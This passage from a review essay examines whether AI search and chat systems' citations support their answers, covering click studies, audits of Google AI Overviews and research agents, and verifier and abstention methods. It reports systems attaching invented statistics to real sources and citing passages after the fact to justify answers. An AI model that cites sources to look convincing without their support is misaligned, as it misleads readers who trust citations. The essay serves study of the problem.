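A citation can only expose a mistake if somebody checks it. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They stopped browsing altogether on 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one. The researchers may have missed some clicks because they counted at most three sources per summary and collected the summaries in April, after the searches.

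Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions on American desktop computers led to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Many ChatGPT sessions don't involve a web search, so there may have been no sources to open. People followed links more often when they were also visiting programming sites (13.6% of sessions) or academic ones (12.9%), although they may have wanted to use the linked site rather than check an answer.

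People check few references even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students use nine chatbots and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They still gave most of the systems average satisfaction ratings above 4 out of 5. The sample is too small for precise estimates.

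The design of the display affects how often people open the sources. In a study of a tool that unfolds citations in stages (*Attribution Gradients*, 2025), people opened more source papers than they did with an ordinary document chatbot, where the median was two. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, most participants opened documents that were on the same page, which also suggests that the display matters.

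When the quotation appears next to the answer, readers can compare the two without leaving the page, so counting clicks underestimates how often they check. But some faults are visible only in the source. If people opened the source of the seizure advice as rarely as they open the sources of AI Overviews, about 10 in 1,000 would reach the page containing the "do not" that the quotation left out.

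Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, argue that researchers should separately measure whether people suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it. A reader can also open the source page and still miss the error. Their review found that people rely less on wrong answers when the answers come with sources. This is compatible with Ding and colleagues' finding that citations increase trust, because sources make checking easier for people who are willing to do it but may make the answer more convincing to people who aren't.

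### Whether showing a passage claims that it supports the answer

A highlighted sentence may be only a suggestion for further reading, though this is disputable. If so, a system that highlights a sentence that doesn't support its answer is unhelpful but not misleading.

When an answer comes with a source sentence, the reader has no obvious explanation for the sentence except that it supports the answer, which favours a stronger reading of the citation. If a librarian answered a question and pointed to a line in a book, the visitor would expect the line to back up the answer. Some systems explicitly present the passage as support, such as the one González and colleagues tested, which introduced each passage with "I found the following evidence". Ouyang and Narechania distinguish search engines, which list links and leave users to find the answers, from chatbots, which write an answer and select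 references to support it.

On the other hand, a highlight may only show where the answer's words came from. When the answer is copied from the source, this information is accurate and useful even if the highlighted sentence doesn't answer the question. Similarly, a list of sources may only show what the system consulted. A program has no intentions, so it's odd to say that it claims anything. Many services also warn that their answers may contain mistakes.

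The point about origin applies to copied answers but not to written ones, whose words may appear nowhere in the source. A citation attached to a particular claim can mean little except that the source supports it. A display that isn't tied to a particular claim can imply less. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes designs that researchers showed to people in interviews. In one, clicking on highlighted text in the answer opened extracts from a relevant web page, which suggests that the extracts support those words. In another, a label below the whole answer read "Researched" and opened to show how many sources the system had consulted, which suggests only that the system looked something up.

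Although a program has no intentions, a company decided how to present the passage and can foresee how people will read it. General warnings are not enough, because they don't identify which citations to doubt, and Blanchard and colleagues found only weak and mixed evidence that such warnings change behaviour.

Legal cases have raised the related question of who is responsible for checking an AI system's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, as Blanchard and colleagues describe it, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Courts have also punished lawyers who submitted documents with citations that an AI system had invented. Neither kind of case concerns a real passage that fails to support an answer, but they suggest that a customer may rely on what a company's system tells them, while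 a professional who passes the answer on has to check it.

A developer who doesn't want to claim that a passage supports the answer can label it "related text" or "source consulted". Without such a label, a reader can reasonably take a passage attached to a specific claim as evidence for that claim.

### Developers' rules for their models

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, including "high standards of honesty". Anthropic uses the document in training.

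Anthropic's standard rules out deliberately creating a false impression with technically true statements, as well as making false ones. A model would break this rule if it cited a passage to look convincing while knowing that the passage didn't support its answer, even if it quoted the passage exactly.

The standard treats some kinds of speech differently. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by thezvi, mentions "performative assertions", such as when a model plays devil's advocate or another character. A user who asks for the best case for one side should therefore expect one-sided quotations, but someone who asks an ordinary factual question has no reason to.

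OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", which determines what a model should do when instructions from OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. It also covers instructions that leave something open. "Cite your sources" is one of these, because it doesn't specify whether each citation has to support the sentence it follows or only show what the model read. A developer who wants each citation to support its sentence should ask for that explicitly.

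A rule against deception can't by itself ensure that the cited passage supports the answer. A model can misread a passage, or fail to notice that the quotation leaves out a date, without trying to mislead anyone. The reader still gets an unsupported answer, so the model has to be good at judging support as well as honest.

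## How often cited passages fail to support answers

The earlier calculation assumed that 80% of a system's quotations support its answers. Measured rates for real systems range from 7% of sentences in one study to 89% of claims in another. Some systems cite much better than others, but the studies also count different things, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

### How researchers measure support

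Most audits follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a set of questions and collect the system's answers.
2. Split each answer into sentences or single claims.
3. Download the pages that the answer cites.
4. Judge whether those pages support each claim. A language model now usually does this.
5. Have people judge a sample of the same claims, and compare their labels with the model's.

Each step can change the result. If the program that splits answers into claims misses some, nobody checks them. If a cited page no longer loads, the researchers have to drop the claim or guess whether the page supported it.

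People are an imperfect standard for judging whether a passage supports a claim. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three annotators with biomedical training whether an article's title and abstract supported a claim. The annotators rated 100 pairs of claims and articles on a five-point scale, then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each pair. Their first ratings matched the agreed label for only 54, 57 and 69 pairs, or 73, 75 and 78 when the scale was reduced to three categories (contradicts, neutral, supports). An automatic judge that matches an agreed human label 75% of the time may therefore be about as reliable as one trained person.

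### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's factual sentences that their citations fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help to support their sentence:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{T_{fs}+T_{ps}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{fs}$ is the number that fully support their sentence. $T_{ps}$ counts citations that support part of their sentence, but only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does.

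The following invented answer has four sentences and cites four pages, A to D.

| Sentence | Pages cited | What the pages contain | Sentence supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle*. | A | A names her as the author | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It came out in 1986 and has two sequels. | B, C | B gives only the year, C only the sequels | Yes | 2 of 2 |
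| Hayao Miyazaki directed the film. | A, D | A doesn't mention the film, D names the director | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The film came out in 2004. | None | | No | None |

Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%. If the system had left out the citation to page C, the second sentence would no longer be fully supported and the citation to page B would no longer count, so both measures would fall to 50%.

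A system could raise its recall by citing dozens of pages for every sentence, but its precision would fall because most of those citations would be useless. Citing only when the match is obvious would do the opposite. A sentence with no citation lowers recall as much as one whose citation contradicts it, although the second is more likely to mislead a reader.

Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. In early 2023 they put 1,450 questions to each, and 34 annotators judged the results. Average recall was 51.5% and average precision was 74.5%. Answers that people rated as more helpful tended to have less precise citations. Liu and colleagues suggest that engines that copied or closely paraphrased their sources cited them more accurately but included text that didn't help answer the question.

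In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported another well-known test, which measured how well eight AI search tools identified news articles from excerpts. Testers from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Some tools invented links or cited copies on other websites. The test doesn't show how often cited passages fail to support answers, because a tool could identify every article correctly and still misreport its contents.

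### Google's AI Overviews

Researchers have since audited Google's AI Overviews several times. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. The searches came from Google's lists of trending topics, and about half were on sports. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all the searches (7,583) and for 64.7% of those worded as questions.

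A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into claims of one fact each. It then compared each claim with the text of every page the overview cited. This produced labels for 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it less directly or less specifically | 4.4% |
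| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page contains it | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, and these make up 11.0% of the claims. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Another claimed that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentioned AXS.

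Two annotators checked the model's extraction and labelling of claims. In 100 overviews, they found fault with 24 of the 1,379 claims it had extracted and identified 273 other facts it had missed, so the audit covers about five-sixths of the facts in the overviews. They also relabelled 100 claims, 20 for each label, and agreed with the model on 98, including every claim it had labelled ambiguous, incorrect or omitted. The other two, one labelled clear and one vague, should have had less favourable labels. Clear and vague claims make up 89% of the total, and the annotators relabelled only 40 of them, which is too few to rule out that 5% of all such claims lack support. That would put the unsupported share at about 15%.

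Other problems probably make the rate too high. About 14% of the citations pointed to social media and video sites such as YouTube and Facebook, which the researchers did not download. If those pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them, which is unlikely, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

Some pages also changed before the researchers could read them. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because the overviews gave current temperatures and forecasts, and the researchers often downloaded the weather pages hours or days later, when the numbers were different. Claims about school closures had the same problem. Because of such pages, even 5.3% is not a firm minimum.

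Among the remaining failures, an unsupported claim was about 2.6 times as likely to be missing from the cited pages as to contradict one of them. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited websites had little to do with whether the claims matched them, so poor sources were not the main cause.

### Medicine and law

Health claims had the highest support rate in that audit, at 94.8%, though the category included only 74 overviews. In a later study of the same product, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found a far lower rate. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors.

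A support verifier called HallOumi compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it and classified 47.1% as supported. Its classifications matched those of human coders for 81 of 100 sample statements, and in 16 of the 19 mismatches, the coders found support and HallOumi did not. After correcting for this strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of cited statements were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages cited for that statement gave this instruction.

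The overviews also contained 4,996 factual statements with no citation. Agnoli and colleagues reported these separately, but they count as failures under citation recall. By the corrected estimate, about 6,900 of the 12,175 cited statements were supported. Including the uncited statements lowers the supported share from 57% to about 40% (6,900 out of 17,171).

Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete by the doctors' criteria (a correlation of 0.01). This may be because many of the citations are post-rationalised, but Agnoli and colleagues point out that their data can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as out-of-date sources.

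Chatbots also answer medical questions with statements that their cited sources do not support. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven language models on 800 questions. About 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its responses were not fully supported. An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reported that its automatic judge agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time.

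Legal research tools also retrieve real documents for a model to work from. Xu and colleagues cite *Hallucination-free?*, a 2025 evaluation of leading legal tools by Magesh and colleagues, as evidence that retrieval does not eliminate invented claims or citation errors.

### Research systems with several agents

"Deep research" systems use several language-model agents to write long reports. A searcher collects pages and extracts or summarises text from them, a researcher turns this material into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Citation errors can occur at any of these stages.

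Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors in three open-source systems, using 20 research questions. They started with sentences in the final report that needed support their citations didn't provide. For each sentence, a language model checked whether the agent that wrote it had received supporting material with citations and had passed those citations on. If the agent had done this correctly, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the material, until they found the error or reached the original source. On a test sample of 50 sentences, 76% of the model's labels matched the ones people had settled on.

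| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were invented content |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most of the failing sentences matched material that the agents had received, but the system had lost the citation, cited only part of the evidence or relied on a note without a source. For example, a research agent in AI-Q cited a press release for the accounting firm PwC's billion-dollar investment in AI, then added that this was about 0.5% of PwC's annual fee income without citing the documents that percentage came from. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader.

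TrajectoryKit's failures were more serious because its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to real sources. TrajectoryKit used a small model for every role, while the other two systems gave the orchestrator a stronger one. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, but they didn't test the systems with their models swapped.

An error by one agent can also pass through later agents that do their own jobs correctly. In one AI-Q run, the searcher summarised some articles about the United States Space Force and added a commitment to put tracking data into joint databases, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated this claim in a note with the articles' addresses, and the orchestrator included it in the report, citing those articles. Comparing the researcher and the orchestrator only with their own inputs would have missed the error,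 because both accurately reported what they received.

Snippets copied from single pages were the most reliable material in AI-Q. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator these snippets instead of the researchers' notes, recall on 50 questions rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The standard errors are between two and four points, so chance could account for some of the gain.

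### Why the rates are hard to compare

A third audit of AI Overviews, Webb (2026), *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, found support for 67% of claims in answers to difficult factual questions from SimpleQA. Webb's company, Oumi, makes HallOumi and sells tools for building similar programs, and it used a newer version of HallOumi to check the claims. The three audits, all done within a year, put the support rate at 89%, 67% and 57%.

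| Study | Questions | What the judge compared | Share supported | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Each claim with all the pages the overview cited | 89% of claims | 42% |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions | Each claim with the linked passages only | 67% of claims | 39% (and correct) |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health conversations | Each cited statement with the pages cited for it | 57% of cited statements | Not given |

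The first two studies report very different rates for individual claims but similar rates for whole answers. Overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit averaged about 13 claims, compared with 3 in Webb's, so each had many more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim independently had an 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported. The actual share was higher, probably because unsupported claims cluster in some overviews. The same data can be reported as "89% of claims" or "42% of answers".

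The results also depend on how much source text is checked. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, which is closer to what a reader would find by reading every source in full. Webb gave the judge only the passages that Google's links pointed to, which is closer to what a reader sees when checking a highlight. That judge would reject a claim whose evidence was in the next paragraph.

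The way partial support is counted can change a rate even more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three models' answers to biomedical research questions. The cited papers fully supported 37.4% of the claims, partly supported 46.7% and did not support 15.9%. The success rate is therefore 37% if partial support counts as failure and 84% if it counts as success. A second judge put the share without support at 10.6%. Splitting sentences into single facts, as Xu and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem because a single fact leaves less room for partial support.

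Auditors must also decide how to count citations to pages they can't read. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), 27.1% of the cited addresses in one audit were unreadable because the pages were inaccessible, had disappeared or contained no text. Agnoli and colleagues set aside 2,618 statements that had no support on the pages they could read but also cited a page they couldn't. Counting all of these as unsupported would lower their estimate of the share of supported statements from 57% to 47%, and counting them all as supported would raise it to 64%. A dead link prevents readers from checking the claim, but it doesn't show that the page never supported it.

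The choice of questions affects results even within one study. AI-Q's recall was 58.7% on Hirsch and colleagues' first 20 questions and 64.5% on the full set of 50. In Agnoli and colleagues' audit, HallOumi classified 52.2% of cited statements as supported for the simplest questions and 46.3% for the most complex. That difference is much too small to explain the gap between their result and the 94.8% for health in Xu and colleagues' audit, so the judges and the kinds of search probably matter too.

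Rates also go out of date as systems change, and they can get worse. Webb compared Google's overviews from late 2025, which used Gemini 2, with those from early 2026, which used Gemini 3. On the same 158 questions, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Liu and colleagues' figures from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to current systems, and comparing them with a 2026 figure doesn't show a trend.

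### What the rates mean for copied answers

Almost all of these figures come from answers that a language model wrote. In AI Overviews, the most common failure is a claim that appears on none of the cited pages. This can't happen when the answer is an exact span from the page shown, so the rates for AI Overviews don't apply to a system that only copies text.

The closest result for copied text comes from two of Hirsch and colleagues' systems, in which 3.8% and 6.4% of snippets had lost necessary context. Each percentage represents only about seven snippets, so the true rates could be quite different. The test also measured only whether the source page supported the snippet, not whether the snippet answered a question.

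The same limit applies to the audits of written answers, which check claims against sources but not against the question. If a system answered the question about the novel *Howl's Moving Castle* with a true, correctly cited statement about the film, the claim would pass every audit described here. A system that copies its answers from sources fails mainly by copying text that doesn't answer the question, so a useful audit would have to judge each answer together with its question, as CLEF's exercise did.

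### Errors in journal articles

Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 "quotations", meaning any claims attributed to a source, in medical publications. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way. About half of these were major errors, in which the source did not support the claim at all or the author seriously misrepresented it. In one minor error, an author wrote of "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate did not improve between the 1980s and 2022.

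The error rate also depends on whether studies count references or quotations. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), an earlier review of 28 studies, reported a total error rate of 25.4%. Some of those studies had counted the entries in the reference list, although authors often cite the same entry more than once. If 25 claims are wrong in an article with 100 references, the rate seems to be 25%, but if the article cites those references 156 times, it is 16%. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the rate for the same 28 studies using estimated numbers of quotations, it fell to 17.0%.

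The human rate is higher than the 11% for AI Overviews on trending searches and much lower than the 43% for AI Overviews on health questions. Neither comparison is fair, because the studies counted different things. Many of the journal studies counted citing an article that only repeats someone else's finding as an error, which would not count as an error in the web audits. None of the journal studies counted claims that needed a citation but lacked one. Still, medical journals publish a substantial number of unsupported citations despite expert authors and peer review, so a rate of zero is a stricter standard than they meet.

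These human errors can also pass into a system's answers without affecting its score. Jin and colleagues used their own support verifier to look for citations in clinical guidelines that did not support the guidelines' claims. People checked 100 of the flagged cases and confirmed a significant proportion, many of them about treatment effects. A system that repeats such a claim and cites the guideline has perfect citation recall and precision, because an audit compares the answer with the guideline and not with the study behind it.

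## Automatic support checks, refusal and quotation as remedies

Readers miss many unsupported answers and seldom open the sources, so developers have looked for ways to catch these answers before anyone sees them. A support verifier can check whether the evidence supports each answer, or the system can learn to refuse when the evidence is inadequate. Developers can also keep answers closer to the source's wording, which makes them easier for readers to check.

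### Checking an answer by entailment

Chen and colleagues built a support verifier for systems that copy their answers from a text. It works in four steps:

1. One language model combines the question and the answer span into a statement.
2. Another rewrites the evidence sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the series" with the name of the series.
3. A third model, trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled for entailment, estimates the probability that the rewritten sentence entails the statement.
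4. The system shows the answer only if this probability is high enough.

The first step can be harder than filling in a blank. One question was "the first vice president of India who became the president later was?" An older rule-based program replaced "who" with the name, which garbled the statement. The trained model correctly put the name at the end.

The second step keeps the input short because the third model learned mostly from single sentences, and a whole passage contains a lot of irrelevant text. Leaving out either the first or second step made the results worse on average, although on two of the five question sets the full passage worked better than the rewritten sentence.

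The table shows the check applied to *Howl's Moving Castle*, with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.5. The sentence about the film makes sense on its own. The sentence about the novel calls it only "the novel of the same name", so the second step fills in the title.

| Statement to check | Evidence sentence | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayao Miyazaki wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle* | Film | 0.03 | Reject |
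| Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle* | Film | 0.02 | Reject |
| Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle* | Novel, as printed | 0.40 | Reject |
| Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel *Howl's Moving Castle* | Novel, rewritten | 0.97 | Accept |
| Hayao Miyazaki wrote *Howl's Moving Castle* | Film | 0.92 | Accept |

After rejecting Miyazaki in the first row, the system could test its second-best span, Jones. The last row comes from the shorter question "Who wrote *Howl's Moving Castle*?" The statement is as ambiguous as the question, so the check accepts it even if the asker meant the book.

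On SQuAD 2.0, an existing entailment model rejected 78.5% of the answers that a question-answering system gave to unanswerable questions. It accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable ones, although it had not been trained on SQuAD data. Whether these rates are good enough depends on how many answers are unsupported. If 100 out of 1,000 were, the check would stop about 79 of them but also reject about 158 good answers.

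In their main tests, Chen and colleagues didn't set a fixed threshold. They ranked answers by confidence and measured accuracy on the top part of the list. Models trained only on ordinary entailment data did poorly at this, so the researchers added examples from Natural Questions and combined the verifier's probability with the answering system's own:

$$\text{confidence}=\mathrm{sigmoid}(w_1\,p_{\text{QA}}+w_2\,p_{\text{entail}})$$

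where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned weights. For the 20% of questions with the highest confidence, this raised the F1 score from 81.6 to 87.1.

In the added examples, the researchers labelled a pair as entailed whenever the system's answer matched the reference answer, even if the evidence was poor. The verifier was therefore trained to accept some pairs it should reject.

### Good answers rejected and bad ones accepted

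Chen and colleagues examined 300 apparent mistakes, of which 220 were rejected answers that matched the reference and 80 were accepted answers that did not. They agreed with 67 of the rejections because the evidence was inadequate, and in another 31 the missing information was elsewhere in the passage. The remaining 122 rejections were real mistakes. The entailment model caused 109 of these, the rewriting step 11, and the statements 2.

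The verifier rejected "Sun Tzu" as the answer to a question about who wrote *The Art of War*. The evidence sentence attributes "the work" to Sun Tzu, and the rewriting step had failed to replace this phrase with the title. The verifier also rejected an answer about what resulted from the development of Florida's railroads. The evidence sentence describes a new railroad and adds that towns grew and farmland was cultivated along it. Most readers would infer that the railroad caused these changes, but the sentence doesn't state this.

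Of the 80 accepted answers, 49 were not really errors. Some differed from the reference only in form, such as "Branson" and "Branson, Missouri", and for others the reference was wrong or incomplete. The remaining 31 were bad answers that the verifier should have rejected. For example, when asked how old the vice president of the United States is, the system answered "Mike Pence". The first step turned the question and answer into "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which a source could easily support although it doesn't answer the question. The verifier also accepted "Daryl" as the name of Daryl's brother in *The Walking Dead*.

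### Four labels instead of two

A developer can't tell from a yes-or-no check what is wrong with a citation. In NLPCC 2026 Task 10, the competition that Li and colleagues entered, systems must assign one of four labels to each pair of a scientific claim and the paper it cites. The examples below are invented, and assume that the cited paper reports a trial in which a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 older patients.

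| Label | Meaning | Example claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The paper directly supports the claim | The drug lowered blood pressure in a small trial of older patients |
| Overstate | The claim goes further than the paper | The drug lowers blood pressure in adults of all ages |
| Topical Match | The paper is on the topic but has no evidence for the claim | The drug is cheaper than its competitors |
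| Irrelevant | The paper is not about the claim | Regular exercise improves sleep |

The program must also name up to three paragraphs as evidence. A joint score counts a claim as correct only if the label is right and at least one named paragraph is one that people marked. For an irrelevant paper, the list of paragraphs must be empty. The final score is the average of this joint score and a label-only score that gives all four labels equal weight.

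Li and colleagues' system came second, with 89.5 for labels, 76.4 for the joint score and 83.0 overall. They take the gap between the first two scores to mean that their system labels claims better than it finds evidence. But they also forgot to empty the evidence list for irrelevant papers, which made up about 18% of the training examples. If the test had a similar share, this mistake could explain the whole gap. In their trials on the training data, where they corrected for it, the joint score was 89.3.

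In those trials, one of the system's models, judged as a simple support check, labeled 28 of 1,133 unsupported claims "Supported" (2.5%) and gave another label to 61 of the 1,029 supported ones (5.9%). These error rates are probably too low, because claims about the same paper could appear in both the training and test data.

The program can label a claim correctly without being able to show a reader why. For supported claims, one version of the program included a marked paragraph among its top three only 78.9% of the time, compared with 97.6% for topical matches. Giving the program the marked paragraphs changed its label score by less than 0.01 points, so its labels hardly depended on finding the best evidence.

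Some of the remaining errors came from words that a claim shared with the cited paper. One claim described "adapters" as hardware modules, but in the cited paper they are small software additions to a model. The program labelled the claim as supported because the name matched.

### A limit on how many unsupported citations slip through

Different verifiers also produce different results on the same text. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, applied five verifiers to the same set of answers about scientific literature, written by four open models. The measured share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the verifier. They also compared three of the verifiers on 300 citations, and 60% to 80% of the citations that one verifier flagged were accepted by another.

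Much of the difference is due to false alarms. The strictest verifier accepted only 25% of the claims that people had labelled as supported. The most lenient accepted 90% of them, but also nearly half of the claims labelled as unsupported.

Goo and colleagues therefore don't rely on any verifier's built-in threshold. They set a new one using citations that people have already judged to be unsupported, a method called *conformal calibration*. The verifier gives each of these $n$ citations a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that support seems more likely. To catch a share $1-\alpha$ of unsupported citations, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take as the threshold the one in position

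$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The system then flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 known unsupported citations and the target is 90%. Then $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th-lowest score. If a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the other 19, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions among theirs. The system flags it if it falls in one of the lowest 18, so the probability of flagging it is 18/20, or 90%. This holds even for a poor verifier, but it will flag many more supported citations to reach the target.

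Rounding up from $n+1$ matters when there are few labelled examples. With 25 examples and a target of 90%, a simple cut-off caught 84.8% of new unsupported citations, while the cut-off with this correction caught 92.2%. With 200 examples, the two cut-offs gave almost the same results.

The guarantee depends on new unsupported citations resembling the ones used for calibration. Goo and colleagues calibrated on 1,375 pairs in which the passage came from the right paper but was the wrong part of it. These were easy to recognise, with an average score of 0.20, and a threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of similar cases. The same threshold caught only 37% of 71 harder cases, in which the passage was closely on topic but did not support the claim. The average score for these was 0.50.

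If 50 of 1,000 citations were unsupported, the checker would miss about 5 if they were all easy cases and about 32 if they were all hard ones. Raising the threshold to 0.83 brought the catch rate on the hard cases back to 90%, but the checker would then flag about 46% of all citations in real answers. At the original threshold, it flagged 3% to 6% of the citations from the two research systems in the study. Real errors probably fall between the easy and hard cases, so the catch rate is hard to predict without labelled examples from the system being checked.

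Goo and colleagues recommend labelling at least 200 flagged citations from that system and recalibrating. But this sample would exclude unsupported citations that scored above the old threshold and so were never flagged. A random sample would avoid this problem but require more labels. If 5% of citations were unsupported, finding 200 of them would take about 4,000 labels.

Their program also tries to repair flagged citations by searching the other retrieved passages for one that supports the claim. In a test where such a passage existed, a simple keyword search ranked it first 69% of the time. Keyword search can't distinguish a passage that supports a claim from one that contradicts it, so the verifier checks each replacement. In real answers, most flagged claims had no supporting passage among those retrieved.

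### Requiring a quotation after every claim

A system can also be designed to produce better evidence in the first place. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, required a model to follow every claim with a document identifier and an exact quotation. They compared three ways of getting it to do so:

- **Instruction:** the prompt describes the format, and nothing enforces it.
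- **Constraint:** the model can only produce text in the right format, and only words from the source while it is quoting.
- **Correction:** the model writes freely, and a program replaces each inexact quotation with the closest match in the cited document.

The scores below measure how well the quotations overlap with the evidence marked for each question, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions | Model | Instruction | Constraint | Correction |
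|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous factual questions) | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| ASQA | Gemma-3-12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| BioASQ | Gemma-3-12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| ExpertQA (32 fields) | Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| ExpertQA | Gemma-3-12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Enforcing the format helped in five of the six cases, often by a lot, but the scores outside ASQA stayed low. A simpler method, which writes the answer first and then searches for matching sentences, scored higher than all of these on ASQA (75.1) and ExpertQA (32.7). However, all of its citations are post-rationalised by design.

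The requirement also had side effects. If a model failed to produce a valid citation after several attempts, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents, which happened for about 40% of ASQA questions. Models often answered yes-or-no questions without any citation. On BioASQ, about 82% of citations pointed to the first two of the five documents. Both models are small, so larger ones may do better.

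A sentence outside the marked evidence may support the answer equally well, so overlap with that evidence isn't the same as support. A language model also rated support directly and gave all three methods high average scores. The researchers checked these ratings against human judgements on only 50 examples.

### Training a system to refuse

A system that finds no adequate evidence should abstain. The no-answer score described earlier was an early way to do this, and GopherCite abstained when its best answer had a low predicted rating. Developers can train the answering model itself to refuse, or leave it unchanged and add a separate program that decides whether to show each answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares these two options.

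*Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension* (Nishida et al., 2021) describes a two-stage system trained to answer questions from HotpotQA or refuse them. The first stage selects sentences, and the second reads only those sentences and outputs either an answer or the label "Can Not Answer". During training, the researchers replaced the correct answer with this label whenever the selection lacked a sentence that people had marked as necessary. They created more such examples by swapping one of the two necessary paragraphs for a similar but unhelpful one. In use, if the second stage refuses, the first stage adds its next-best sentence and the system tries again, with up to five sentences.

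They compared it with a system that reads everything at once and had also learned to refuse.

| Necessary sentences missing | Questions | Two-stage system refused | Single-stage system refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,089 | 25.3% | 13.3% |
| One | 3,418 | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Two | 1,504 | 96.8% | 94.8% |
| Three or more | 374 | 98.4% | 96.8% |

The biggest difference is in the second row, where a system can often guess the answer from the sentences that remain. Over the whole test, the two-stage system gave about 470 fewer answers without sufficient evidence than the other system, but it refused about 250 more questions that it could have answered.

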